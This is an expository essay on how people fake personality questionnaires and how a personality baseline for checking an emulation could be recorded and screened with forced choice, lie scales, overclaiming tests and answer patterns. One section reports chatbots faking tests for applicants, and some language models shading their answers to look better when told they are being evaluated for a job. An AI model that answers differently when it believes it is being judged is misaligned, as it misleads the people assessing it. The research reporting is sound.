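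People adjust their answers to whoever they think will judge them. *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical when evaluated* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people presented themselves as more analytical and less emotional when they knew an AI program would assess them. A person who expects an AI system to read their baseline might do the same.

Most studies of faking measure how far people move from their honest answers, but Geiger, Bärwaldt and Wilhelm (2021), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, measured how closely answers matched a target profile. They asked 134 adults to fill in a work-style questionnaire as applicants for three jobs: security guard, insurance clerk and software developer. The ideal profile for each job came from ratings in an occupational database, and each participant's score was the correlation between their answers and that profile. Giving the top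 answer to every question earned no credit, because identical answers don't rise and fall with the profile.

The participants also tried to fake depression, and separately a disorder involving physical symptoms, without appearing to have other disorders. People who did well at one task tended to do well at the others, though this was only weakly true of the insurance clerk task. Faking ability correlated at .54 with general mental ability, which the researchers measured with memory tasks, and at .58 with recognising emotions in faces. Both figures are estimates with measurement error removed, and the sample was small.

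A correlation measures only whether someone matched the shape of the profile. If a faker's answers were all one point too high, they would still correlate perfectly with the target. The faker would get the top score in this study but fail a check that requires scores to be within 0.3 points of the target.

Intelligence matters much less when people are just trying to score well. *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores* (Schilling, Becker and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 studies with 46,265 participants. When nothing was at stake, cognitive ability was unrelated to conscientiousness (a correlation of .00) and barely related to emotional stability (.04). In selection, these correlations rose to .13 and .18. Applying for a job doesn't make intelligent people more conscientious, so the rise suggests that they fake more, or more effectively.

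The correlation with conscientiousness was .25 in simulated selection but only .08 among real applicants. Schilling and colleagues had expected this difference, because laboratory instructions give everyone a similar reason to fake, so the differences between people come from how well they can do it. Real applicants also differ in whether they want to. It also takes little thought to move every answer towards the flattering end, whereas someone imitating a security guard has to work out which traits matter for the job.

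The evidence that coaching helps less intelligent people catch up is thin, though the idea is plausible. In the 2010 experiment, more intelligent people scored higher on impression management when they were uncoached, but not when they were coached. Yet coaching did not detectably change how intelligence related to any of the Big Five scores. In the 1996 study of integrity tests, more intelligent people tended to score higher whether or not they were coached.

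Someone who knows both the target scores and the scoring key needs hardly any intelligence to fake a match. About 9.5 million sets of answers give a conscientiousness score of 3.5 on the BFI-2. An impostor who had seen someone's five scores could match all of them exactly without knowing how that person answered any item.

### Using AI as the coach

An applicant can now paste a job description and a questionnaire into a chatbot and ask for the best answers. In an early test of this, Phillips and Robie (2023) gave two personality questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper. GPT-4 faked better than 99.6% of a student sample on a questionnaire that people find easy to fake, and better than 91.8% on a harder one, where most of the other models did poorly. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a review by the test publisher Hogrefe, which has a commercial interest in the answer, reports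 that the models had more trouble faking integrity than conscientiousness.

Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) later found less impressive results for ChatGPT in *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* They ran two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently do better than people. The coaching, as Hogrefe describes it, revealed that the test contained tools for detecting faking, a warning that a person using a chatbot can pass on in one sentence. It hardly changed impression management scores for either people or ChatGPT. But it sharply reduced ChatGPT's overclaiming (claiming to know things that don't exist), and after coaching ChatGPT and people did not differ meaningfully on that check.

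Fu and Shi gave their questionnaire to twelve chatbots that didn't know which answers the company wanted, including GPT-5-chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared their answers with the company's reference answers. Eleven of the twelve typically missed by more than two points on the nine-point scale. DeepSeek-R1 came closest, with a typical error of 1.6 points and a correlation of .78, while most of the others correlated between .3 and .5. The models tended to describe a generically ideal worker and to agree with nearly everything, including statements the company wanted applicants to reject. The study covers one questionnaire, with one run per model. The company's preferences were odd enough that a clever human applicant might have missed them too, and either a model or a human could have copied them if they had leaked.

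Language models may give flattering answers even when the user doesn't ask for them. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, tested seven models, including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. When the prompt said their answers were part of selection for a job at a psychological treatment centre, but didn't tell them to fake, most models gave answers that made them look less manipulative and self-important than when the prompt promised privacy. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) reports that nine models playing invented people with known personalities shifted strongly towards flattering answers on ordinary rating scales, and much less when they had to choose between equally flattering statements.

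The models in both studies answered for themselves or for invented characters, so the results are only indirect evidence about chatbots that help real applicants. Newer models are more capable than most of those tested so far, so the 2023 and 2025 results probably understate how well a chatbot can now fake.

So far, AI help has had little measurable effect on scores in real selection. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool compared large samples of applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The changes were close to zero and went in both directions. A likely reason is that few applicants were using AI. *Candidate Generative AI Use in Pre‐Hire Employment Assessments* (2026) reports that in 2024, fewer than 3% of 5,675 applicants said they had used generative AI on an assessment, though up to 19% said they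 had used it together with tools such as search engines. Reported use had risen by 2025. Applicants have reason not to admit using AI, so the true figures may be higher.

Average scores can look flat even if AI greatly helps the applicants who use it. If 3% of applicants gained 1 SD from a chatbot, the average would rise by only 0.03 SD, which no employer would notice. Anyone judging a single person's baseline needs to know whether that person had help, and they can't learn that from the average.

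People recording a baseline at home might turn to a chatbot more readily than job applicants do, because answering sixty items is tedious and they wouldn't be cheating a competitor. Fu and Shi found that different models' answers mostly correlated above .7 with each other. Baselines recorded this way would therefore tend to look alike, and a match with one of them would be weak evidence that an emulation is accurate.

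## Recording the baseline so that it is harder to fake

Whoever records a baseline chooses the format and wording of the questions, the instructions, and the circumstances in which the person answers. Most of the choices that make faking harder also have drawbacks. The best-studied of these choices is *forced choice*, a format in which people pick between statements instead of rating each one.

### Making people choose between faults

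On a rating scale, people can rate themselves favourably on every statement. In *Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?*, Wetzel, Frick and Brown (2020) tested the Big Five Triplets, a questionnaire that prevents this. It has 60 statements, as many as the BFI-2, in 20 blocks of three. The person ranks the statements in each block from the best description of themselves to the worst. One block consists of "I am not interested in other people's problems", "I am a loner" and "I dislike myself".

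These three statements concern agreeableness, extraversion and neuroticism, and all are unflattering. To match them, the developers asked 33 psychology students how well each statement in a larger pool fitted society's expectations, then grouped statements with similar ratings. Someone who wants to look good has to decide which fault to admit. The developers hope that person will find no obviously best order and answer truthfully instead.

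Rankings carry less information than ratings. Three statements can be ranked in six ways, so twenty blocks hold at most 52 bits, compared with 139 for the BFI-2. Partly for this reason, the reliability of the five trait scores ranged from .68 to .84 in the matched triplets, compared with .79 to .91 when people rated much the same statements one at a time. A baseline made from rankings therefore needs a wider tolerance when it is used to check an emulation.

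### Turning rankings into scores

Suppose a block contains three flattering statements about three different traits. The simplest scoring gives two points to the trait the respondent ranks first, one to the second and none to the third. Every block is then worth three points, so everyone gets a total of 60 points over twenty blocks. A person who is organised, outgoing and curious may get the same scores as someone who is none of these things.

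Psychologists call such scores *ipsative*. They show which traits are strongest within a person, but not whether that person has more of a trait than somebody else. They also distort the correlations between traits, because points given to one trait can't go to another. As *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* explains, the average correlation between k ipsative scales has to be −1/(k − 1), or −.25 for five traits, whatever the true correlations are.

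A tester could still give the emulation the same blocks and compare its ipsative profile with the original's. But if all five traits were weaker in the emulation by the same amount, it would tend to produce the same rankings, and the profiles would match.

*Quasi-ipsative* formats loosen the constraint. Martínez and Salgado define them as formats in which the scores don't add up to the same total for everyone, and a gain on one trait doesn't have to lower another. One way to do this is to mix flattering and unflattering statements in a block. For example, a block might have one flattering statement and two unflattering ones, with the points reversed for the unflattering ones, so that ranking a fault last earns two points. The block is then worth five points if the flattering statement is ranked first, three if second and one if last. The total therefore partly reflects the person's overall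 level, but the best answer is obvious again.

*Thurstonian item response models* use a more elaborate method of scoring. They assume that each statement has a "utility" for each person, meaning how well it describes them, and that people rank statements by utility. The utility is μ + λη + an error, where η is the person's level on the trait, λ is how strongly the statement reflects the trait, and μ is how readily people endorse the statement in general. A ranking of three statements gives three pairwise results. The probability that someone prefers statement 1 to statement 2 is

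Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂ + λ₁η₁ − λ₂η₂) / √(ψ₁ + ψ₂)],

where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the variances of the errors and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Software estimates the properties of the statements from many people's answers, then looks for the trait levels that best explain each person's choices.

Suppose two statements about different traits have equal μ, and both have λ = 0.8 and ψ = 0.36. Someone one SD above average on both traits and someone one SD below average on both will each prefer the first statement half the time, so their choices don't distinguish them. If the second statement is unflattering, with λ = −0.8, the person above average prefers the first statement about 97% of the time and the person below average about 3%.

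The model can recover people's levels well only if the blocks contain information about them. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) ran simulations in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* and found that Thurstonian scores stayed partly ipsative when all the statements pointed the same way, even in a questionnaire measuring 30 traits. *It's All Relative* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 49 samples of real answers. Item response scoring did not fully solve the problem unless some blocks mixed statements of unequal desirability, and those blocks are easier to fake.

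### How much forced choice helps

Wetzel and colleagues measured this trade-off. They randomly assigned 1,867 people to the matched triplets, a version with a flattering statement swapped into seven blocks, or ordinary ratings. In the block above, "I warm up to others quickly" replaced "I am a loner". Everyone first answered honestly, then as if applying to a master's programme in psychology. Conscientiousness rose by 0.47 SD in the matched version, 0.63 in the mixed version and 1.62 with ratings. Experts who answered as the ideal applicant could gain only 0.74 SD in the matched version, compared with 3.06 with ratings.

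Meta-analyses disagree about how much the forced-choice format reduces faking. Cao and Drasgow's *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019) put the average inflation of forced-choice scores at only 0.06 SD. Martínez and Salgado object that one study of more than 120,000 people dominated that result. Its supposedly honest respondents took the test alongside real selection tests, and nobody told them it was only for research, so they probably had as much reason to fake as the comparison group.

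Martínez and Salgado recommend quasi-ipsative formats, based on their meta-analysis of 82 samples. In their headline figures, faking raised conscientiousness scores by 0.49 SD on quasi-ipsative formats and 1.27 SD on ipsative ones, both corrected for measurement error. But these figures come only from experiments that tested the same people twice, and the ipsative one rests on six samples with 366 people. The order reverses in experiments with separate groups (0.64 for quasi-ipsative formats, 0.20 for ipsative ones) and among applicants (0.43 and 0.15). Chawota and colleagues likewise found that more ipsative questionnaires resisted inflation better but measured the intended traits less well. The case for quasi-ipsative formats is therefore that they measure people better, since their supposed advantage against faking looks doubtful.

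Martínez and Salgado also conclude that faking is partly a laboratory phenomenon, because effects were smaller among applicants than in experiments. This holds for emotional stability, which rose by 0.42 SD when experimenters tested people twice but was slightly lower among applicants than in the comparison groups. For conscientiousness, the effects were nearly the same, at 0.43 SD among applicants and 0.42 and 0.47 SD in the two kinds of experiment.

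The best estimate of the benefit probably comes from *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023), which used only studies that had matched versions of both formats. Faking raised scores by 0.41 SD with forced choice and 0.75 SD with ratings, or by 0.61 and 0.99 SD on traits that were desirable in the situation. The increase was therefore roughly two-fifths smaller with forced choice. If the same proportion held for a real applicant, the 0.35 points that ordinary faking adds to conscientiousness would fall to about 0.2.

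A question format can reduce the average effect of faking without making each person's score much more truthful. In Wetzel and colleagues' experiment, honest and faked scores on the same trait correlated at .13 to .36 in the matched triplets, hardly better than the .19 to .31 for ratings. If the correlation is .3 and both sets of scores are equally spread, the differences between people's honest and faked scores have a standard deviation about 1.2 times that of the trait scores, even after the average rise is removed. A determined faker can therefore leave a baseline that is nearly useless for identifying them, whichever format the tester chose, though most people recording a baseline would presumably fake less than volunteers told to do their best.

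Evidence also conflicts on whether forced choice protects the scores' ability to predict behaviour. Speer and colleagues found that faked forced-choice scores predicted better than faked ratings. Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021), in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, found no such advantage among 652 online workers, using both explicit instructions to fake and a subtler incentive. Forced choice reduced inflation in their study, but people seemed to respond by faking selectively on the traits that matter at work.

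One reason matching fails is that people judge statements differently when they see them side by side. Frick (2021), in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, reanalysed the triplets to see which blocks people could fake. In one supposedly matched block, fakers agreed on ranking "I like to talk to strangers" above statements about worrying and having difficulty imagining things. Matching did help, since all seven mixed blocks were easier to fake than their matched counterparts. Frick recommends matching single statements first, then testing whole blocks on people who are trying to fake and replacing any block where they agree on the best order.

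Desirability also depends on the audience. The students rated desirability by what society expects, whereas the fakers were trying to get a university place. Someone recording a baseline for their children might care more about seeming warm than seeming punctual, so a test-maker would need to ask raters to imagine that situation.

### Warnings, neutral wording and time limits

Adding a warning is easier than developing a new questionnaire. *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests* (Moon, Daljeet and colleagues, 2025) pooled about three dozen studies and found that warnings reduced faking by 0.31 SD on average. The most effective kind, which addressed people's motivation, ability and opportunity to fake, reduced it by 0.36 SD. On the conscientiousness scale, 0.31 SD is about 0.19 points, more than half of the ordinary shift. But warnings were least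 effective in recruitment settings and outside student samples, and Moon and colleagues expect every kind to fail in some circumstances.

ITB Academic Tests points out that warnings can make honest but self-critical people anxious, and that it is false to claim that all faking will be detected. An anxious person might rate themselves too low, which would also spoil a baseline. It is also unclear what a tester could threaten someone with if the check takes place after their death.

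Assessors could truthfully warn people that exaggerating may cause an accurate emulation to fail the check. This gives anyone who wants a faithful emulation a reason to be honest. But anyone who would prefer an improved version of themselves could learn from the warning that exaggerating might help them get one.

Another approach is to rewrite the statements so that neither end of the scale sounds much better. "Tends to be lazy" might become "Leaves tasks until they need doing". Bäckström and Björklund (2023), in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, argue that neutral wording is needed even with forced choice. They built artificial forced-choice answers from people's ordinary ratings. The two formats gave similar information about traits when there were many blocks and a mixture of positive and reversed statements. They infer that both formats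 also pick up the tendency to give desirable answers.

Their simulations are good evidence that forced choice doesn't automatically remove this bias, but they don't measure how much neutral wording would reduce deliberate faking. Neutral statements would at least ease the conflict between matching statements and measuring levels, because a statement about introversion could be as attractive as one about extraversion. However, according to ITB Academic Tests, a questionnaire with only mild statements may fail to pick out people at the extremes. That matters for an emulation check because unusual scores are the most useful for telling people apart.

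There is less reason to use time limits. The 2010 coaching experiment found no detectable effect from a limit, which is meant to deny fakers the time to work out the best answer. On a rating scale, the flattering answer is often obvious at a glance. A limit might hinder fakers more when they have to compare three statements, but it would also hinder slow readers. If an emulation ran much slower or faster than a living brain, the tester would also have to decide what counted as the same limit.

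### When to record, and how often

Removing the reason for faking is better than making faking difficult. The comparisons by Loy and colleagues and by Hu and Connelly suggest that people answer more truthfully when less is at stake. This is a reason to record a baseline early, before the person has begun to arrange an emulation or knows who will judge it. People change, though, so an old baseline may be out of date even if it is honest.

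Confidentiality should also help, but it can't be complete, because someone has to compare the baseline with the emulation's answers. A tester could promise to tell relatives only whether the emulation matched, not what the person answered. This helps only if the person believes the promise, and even then they may care what the tester thinks.

Repeating the questionnaire makes the baseline more precise. With an SD of 0.6 and a retest reliability of .83, each sitting has a standard error of about 0.25 points. If the person and the emulation each answered four times and the errors were independent, the difference between their averages would have an SD of about 0.17 points, compared with 0.35 for one sitting each. With a tolerance of 0.3 points, the check would then wrongly reject an accurate emulation on conscientiousness about 9% of the time, down from about 40%. If people remember their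 earlier answers, the errors aren't independent and the improvement would be smaller.

But repeating the questionnaire doesn't remove an exaggeration that the person makes every time. If all four sittings were 0.35 points too high, an accurate and honest emulation would fail as often as before, but one wrongly built to share the exaggeration would fail only 9% of the time instead of about 40%. More sittings make a biased baseline more misleading, so it makes sense to reduce the person's reasons for faking first.

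### What the person stands to gain

A personality questionnaire isn't low-stakes for someone preparing for emulation, even though they aren't competing for a job. They may want their family to remember them as kinder than they were, or hope that the emulation will be better than they are. Unlike a job applicant, who doesn't become more conscientious by getting the job, they might in a sense get the personality they claimed if their emulation had to match an exaggerated baseline.

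People who hope for an improved emulation may describe the person they want it to be, without thinking of this as lying. One remedy would be to let them fill in the questionnaire twice, once as they are and once as they would like to be, though it is a guess that this would make the first set of answers more honest. Ratings of how good it is to fit each description, like those Bainbridge collected, could also help a test-maker match statements that this particular person finds equally flattering.

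Sincere overconfidence is less of a problem than faking. Frick distinguishes faking from self-deception, in which people believe their own flattering answers. Someone who wrongly thinks they are well organised will probably say so at every sitting, and a faithful emulation should share the mistake. The score is an inaccurate measure of the person's behaviour, but it can still be compared with the emulation's score.

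If the original answered frankly but an accurate emulation exaggerates because it has more at stake, their answers will differ. Forced-choice questions help because they limit exaggeration in both sets of answers, whereas recording the baseline early helps only with the original's.

On present evidence, it is most sensible to record the baseline early and privately, over several sittings, using mostly matched forced-choice blocks and a few mixed ones to recover the person's trait levels. A truthful warning may help a little, but a time limit probably won't. These precautions limit distortion by the person, but they don't hide the finished baseline from a builder that is given it.

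## Checking the baseline with lie scales and overclaiming tests

A tester may have to judge a baseline that someone else recorded years earlier, without any of these precautions. If the person answered some extra questions at the same sitting, their answers may help show whether they were trying to look good. Psychologists have mostly used questions about virtues that few people have and questions about things that do not exist.

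### Claims to unlikely virtues

A *lie scale* is a set of statements about unlikely virtues and common faults. Invented examples of the virtues are "I have never been late for an appointment", "I read every contract in full before I sign it" and "I have never passed on gossip". A statement about a fault might be "I sometimes blame other people for my mistakes", for which the suspicious answer is no. The scorer counts the virtues the person claims and the faults they deny.

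Suppose a scale has ten such statements, and one person in ten really has each virtue. If the virtues were unrelated, fewer than one person in a million could truthfully claim eight or more of them, and a score of 8 would almost prove that someone was lying. But virtues tend to go together. Someone who is never late is probably also more likely to read contracts, so truthful high scores are much more common than that, though psychologists have argued for decades about how much more.

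The MMPI, the original version of the clinical questionnaire MMPI-2, had two scales of this kind. The L scale (for "lie") covers minor faults that nearly everyone can admit to. The K scale uses subtler statements to detect defensiveness, and psychologists add part of the K score to some of the clinical scores to correct for defensiveness. In 1960 Crowne and Marlowe published a scale of 33 true-or-false statements for general use. *Self-Deception, Impression Management, and Motivating Contexts* (Michels, 2004) reports that they first treated a high score as evidence of deliberate faking, but gradually came to see it as a sign of a lasting need for approval.

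Paulhus later separated deliberate *impression management* from sincere overconfidence, which he called *self-deceptive enhancement*. An overconfident person might agree that "I am almost never wrong about people" (also an invented item). His questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, measures each with twenty statements, rated from 1 to 7. In his preferred scoring, only a 6 or 7 in the flattering direction earns a point. The impression management scale is the useful one for checking a baseline, because faking matters more there than sincere mistakes.

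### How well lie scales detect faking

Impression management scores rise a lot when people fake on request. *Detecting Faking on Self-Report Measures Using the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* (2023) describes an experiment in which Paulhus and colleagues gave 370 students different instructions. Students who answered honestly averaged 5.3 out of 20 on impression management. Those who emphasized their good points averaged 10.8, those who faked good while trying not to arouse suspicion averaged 12.0, and those who posed as the best possible candidate averaged 14.1. Self-deceptive enhancement scores did not differ reliably between the groups.

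In a newer experiment reported in the article, 448 students answered honestly and then tried to make either the best or the worst possible impression. Impression management scores rose by 1.69 SD among those faking good. With the best scoring methods, the scales correctly classified 85% to 93% of the sets of answers as honest or faked, although faking good was harder to detect than faking bad. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best for these students, so those cut-offs would probably do slightly worse with other people.

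Michels led some participants to believe that their answers could gain them something desirable, and others that nothing depended on their answers, but he told no one to fake. The impression management items still detected distortion, while self-deceptive enhancement behaved like an ordinary personality trait.

Evidence from real applicants is harder to get, because researchers must test the same people again when less is at stake. Filipkowski (2012), in *Impression Management across Applicant and Incumbent Contexts*, used records of people who took the same personality tests as applicants and as employees. The people whom the impression management scale identified as fakers had room to raise their scores. On extraversion, they averaged 13.88 as employees and 19.16 as applicants. The non-fakers averaged 19.00 even as employees, so they had little to gain by exaggerating.

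### Claims to know things that do not exist

An *overclaiming test* looks like a survey of general knowledge. People rate how familiar they are with a list of names and terms, most of them real and a few invented. *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)* (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of "Vesuvius eruption", which is real, and "Troisdorf catastrophe", which is invented. A virtuous person has no more reason than anyone else to claim to recognize a catastrophe that never happened. But people can be honestly mistaken, because an invented name may sound like something they once read about.

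Counting only how many items a person claims to know would confuse people who know a lot with people who claim a lot. Psychologists therefore use two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of real items the person claims to know, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of invented items they claim to know. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The knowledge score is z(H) − z(F), and the score for bias towards claiming is [z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

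Suppose a test has 40 real items and ten invented ones. Anna claims to know 32 of the real items and two of the invented ones, so H is 80% and F is 20%. Her knowledge score is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and her bias is 0. Ben claims to know 38 real items and five invented ones, so H is 95% and F is 50%. His knowledge score is 1.64, almost the same as Anna's, but his bias is 0.82. The bias score is imprecise when a test has so few invented items. If Anna had claimed one more invented item, her bias would have risen to 0.16.

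Hoffmann, Diedenhofen and Müller (2022), in *The utility of overclaiming questionnaires depends on the fit between test content*, gave a test with 30 real and 12 invented words to 432 people, mostly students. Those who pretended to be applying for a job as a science journalist had bias scores 1.14 SD higher than those who answered honestly, and those who pretended to be applying as psychotherapists scored 0.89 SD higher. A cut-off at −0.2 would have caught half of the would-be journalists. If the honest scores roughly follow a bell curve, it would also have misclassified about 4% of the honest group as fakers.

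Within each group of pretend applicants, however, bias correlated only weakly with scores on two personality scales (.16 to .28). Overclaiming seems better for detecting that a group is faking than for identifying which members are faking most.

People also overclaim more when the knowledge seems useful to them. In two earlier studies, overclaiming academic knowledge was a good sign of faking among people who pretended to apply to a university, but a very poor one among people who pretended to apply for a job in a shop. Dunlop and colleagues suspected that the shop applicants saw no point in looking scholarly. They had 252 people answer both honestly and as if applying for an accounts clerk job. Bias rose by 0.75 SD on items relevant to the job and by 0.43 SD on irrelevant ones. Bias on the relevant items correlated at .39 with how much people had inflated their personality scores.

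Dunlop and colleagues also studied 519 real applicants for firefighting jobs in Western Australia, using an overclaiming test about firefighting. Overclaiming correlated at .24 with a lie scale and at .23 with the number of extreme, flattering answers on a personality questionnaire. Among the 134 applicants who reached the interview, it correlated at .21 with how much they promoted themselves and flattered the interviewers. Overclaimers described themselves as slightly more sincere and modest than other applicants did (a correlation of .10).

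All these correlations are weak, and even the one of .24 means only about 6% shared variation. The applicants answered only when something was at stake, so the study can't show how many of the fakers the test would have caught.

In their last experiment, 259 online workers took a test about politics, once for research and again three weeks later when applying for a well-paid task. Bias rose by only 0.38 SD, and few people claimed to know the invented items either time. All of the applicants got the task, which paid a dollar for each opinion they gave on a political proposal. They were told to skip any proposal they knew too little about. People who had overclaimed more as applicants were more likely to give an opinion on the one nonsense proposal, which suggests that at least some overclaiming is dishonesty rather than confusion.

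A useful overclaiming test would be harder to write for an emulation's baseline than for a job application, because the tester would have to guess what the person wanted others to admire. Someone applying to be a firefighter has an obvious reason to claim knowledge of firefighting, but someone who wants their children to remember them as patient gains nothing by claiming to know about the Troisdorf catastrophe. Some of the most likely things a person would want to be admired for, such as kindness, aren't a kind of knowledge.

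### Whether high scorers are lying

The main objection to lie scales is that people with high scores may be telling the truth. Röhner, Thoss and Uziel (2023), in *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring*, warn that the scales partly or mostly measure traits such as conscientiousness, agreeableness and self-control, so testers may suspect conscientious people of faking. They also reanalysed data from 260 people who had faked their extraversion scores on request. Machine-learning models mostly failed to predict, from changes in a person's answers, whether that person scored high or low on impression management.

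Some of the evidence most awkward for lie scales comes from experiments in which people can cheat. *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) cites two in which people with higher impression management scores behaved less dishonestly. *A Meta‐Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style* combined self-ratings with ratings by other people and found that lie scales do pick up some of the inflation in self-ratings, but reflect conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness more strongly. Hogan Assessments, which sells personality tests, goes further and cites research linking high impression management scores to stable marriages and greater life satisfaction.

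Lanz and colleagues tested the rival explanations with economic games, in which people decide whether to share money or cooperate. They reasoned that people with high lie-scale scores should be more generous if they are really virtuous, and less generous if they only pretend to be. Across 41 samples with 8,980 participants, the correlation between lie-scale scores and generosity was .04. They conclude that the scales don't clearly measure either faking or virtue, and that researchers and practitioners should stop using them.

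The games are a crude test of this, because giving money to a stranger has little to do with punctuality or gossip. Volunteers in such studies also have much less reason than job applicants to lie on a questionnaire, so the result is weak evidence about high scores when a job is at stake.

In *Can faking be measured with dedicated validity scales?*, Guenole, Brown and Lim defend the scales. They had 516 people answer Paulhus's questionnaire both honestly and as if they badly wanted a job. Scores on both scales rose under the job instruction, and the scales worked in much the same way under both instructions, which the researchers take as support for using them when something is at stake. They also estimate that about a third of the participants did not follow the instruction to fake. If that is typical, the average rise in such experiments understates how much scores rise among people who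 do fake.

Both sides can be right about their own evidence. When people have no reason to fake, their scores differ largely because they behave and see themselves differently. When they do fake, their scores rise above what they would otherwise have been. A score of 12 on the impression management scale could therefore come from an ordinary person who is faking or from a scrupulous person who isn't. A researcher comparing two groups can ignore this, because random assignment spreads the scrupulous people evenly between them. The objection is serious for a tester with one person's baseline, because a single score doesn't show what that person would have scored without faking.

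### Why a correction does not recover the honest score

Ellingson, Sackett and Hough (1999), in *Social desirability corrections in personality measurement*, tested whether correcting with a lie scale could subtract the exaggeration from a person's other scores. Their participants answered both honestly and while faking, and the corrected scores did not come close to the honest ones.

Suppose Clara and David both score 4.3 on conscientiousness and 1.5 SDs above average on a lie scale. Clara is as orderly as she claims, but David's honest score would be 3.5. A tester who subtracts 0.3 points for each SD on the lie scale gives both of them a corrected score of 3.85, which is 0.45 points too low for Clara and 0.35 too high for David. Both baselines are then wrong by more than the check's tolerance of 0.3 points. Changing the size of the correction wouldn't help, because any formula that uses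 only these two scores must give Clara and David the same result, and no number lies within 0.3 points of both 4.3 and 3.5.

A faker who avoided claiming unlikely virtues, as coached people often do, would get no correction. A correction can remove only the part of the exaggeration that the lie scale or overclaiming test predicts. In the accounts clerk experiment, bias correlated at .39 with how much people inflated their scores. With a correlation of that size, even the best correction leaves √(1 − 0.39²), or 92%, of the spread in how much people exaggerate.

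Corrections may still be useful to employers. Filipkowski found that correcting salespeople's scores, or removing those with high impression management scores, improved the job performance of the selected group, although the red-herring meta-analysis found that adjusted scores did not predict performance better. An employer who hires many people can benefit even if the correction is wrong for some of them, but an emulation check depends on one person's scores, so errors can't average out across people.

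### Acting on a high or low score

A high score justifies looking for more evidence before rejecting the baseline. Suppose, as before, that 30% of people fake, which is close to the 32% that *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* cites for US job applicants. Suppose also that a lie scale correctly classifies 85% of both fakers and honest people, which is at the lower end of the accuracy in the student experiment. Then 71% of the people with high scores are faking and 29% are honest. Many of the honest ones will be unusually conscientious, so a tester who rejected every baseline with a high score would lose some of the people whose profiles are easiest to distinguish from other people's.

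If the person is still alive, the tester can ask them to retake the questionnaire in private, with less at stake, and include the lie scale both times. Real virtues should last from one sitting to the next, so a lie-scale score that falls sharply along with the flattering trait scores is better evidence of faking than a single high score. If the lie-scale score stays high, the person may be virtuous or may be exaggerating both times.

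If the person has died, the tester can keep the recorded scores but treat those on desirable traits as more likely to be too high than too low. An emulation that scores 0.35 points below a suspicious baseline on conscientiousness should then cause less concern than one that scores 0.35 points above it.

It would also help to give the emulation the same lie scale. If its conscientiousness and lie-scale scores are both lower than the person's, perhaps the person exaggerated and the emulation answered frankly. But an emulation that was less scrupulous than the person would produce the same pattern. The comparison can suggest why the profiles differ, but it doesn't justify counting a failed match as a successful one.

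A low score is less reassuring if the person knew how the test detects faking. With the figures above, a low lie-scale score reduces the probability of faking from 30% to 7%. A score below the overclaiming cut-off that caught half of the would-be journalists reduces it only to 18%. If fakers who know how to avoid detection score no higher than honest people, a low score from someone with that knowledge leaves the probability at 30%. So the tester should not accept a very flattering baseline just because the lie-scale score is low, especially if the person could have read about such scales beforehand.

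## Checking the baseline with answer patterns and response times

Many baselines won't include a lie scale or an overclaiming test. The tester will still have the answers and, if the person filled in the questionnaire on a computer, may have a record of how long each answer took. Faking leaves traces in both, and psychologists have developed methods for detecting them.

### Finding faking in the answers

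A *covariance index* measures agreement between answers that are normally unrelated. Suppose talkativeness is unrelated to tidiness among honest people. Someone who wants to look good is likely to claim both, so faking makes the two answers correlated. Nie's *Examining the Effectiveness of the Identify and Removal Faking Correction Strategy* (2021) describes how the index's developers picked pairs of adjectives whose ratings were almost uncorrelated (between −.03 and .03) when nothing was at stake. To score a person, they express each rating in standard deviations above or below the average, multiply the two numbers in each pair, and average the products.

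If someone rates themselves 1.5 SDs above average for talkativeness and 1.2 above for tidiness, the product of the two ratings is 1.8. An honest person usually has a mixture of positive and negative products that roughly cancel, while a faker's are mostly positive. But multiplying two negative numbers also gives a positive product, so a gloomy person who rates themselves low on everything can get a high score too. The developers' index classified only 61.5% of people correctly.

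The *idiosyncratic item* method uses items on which fakers disagree about the best answer. For example, some applicants might think that employers want daring people, and others that daring people worry employers. Honest answers to such an item cluster around one point on the scale, while faked answers cluster around two or three. The developers found eleven adjectives like this. They scored an answer +1 if it was more common among people told to fake, −1 if it was more common among honest people, and 0 otherwise. Someone with a total above zero counts as a faker. They built this scoring key on half of their data and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. It was right 72% of the time in one test and 82% in the other.

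Machine learning starts without a theory of what faked answers look like. Researchers give a program many sets of answers labelled "honest" or "faked", and it searches for rules that separate them. A *decision tree* applies such rules in sequence. It might check whether a person strongly agreed with item 12 and, if so, whether they strongly disagreed with item 30. A single large tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. A *random forest* reduces this problem by growing many small trees, each from a random selection of people and items, and averaging their results. *Boosted trees* grow one after another, each giving more weight to the cases the earlier ones got wrong. Nie cites a study in which a random forest classified 74% of people correctly and boosted trees 76%.

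These percentages come from different samples, so they don't show which method is best. *A Comparison of the Response-Pattern-Based Faking Detection Methods* (Nie, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared all three by repeatedly drawing samples from real data under different conditions. Machine learning did best in most conditions.

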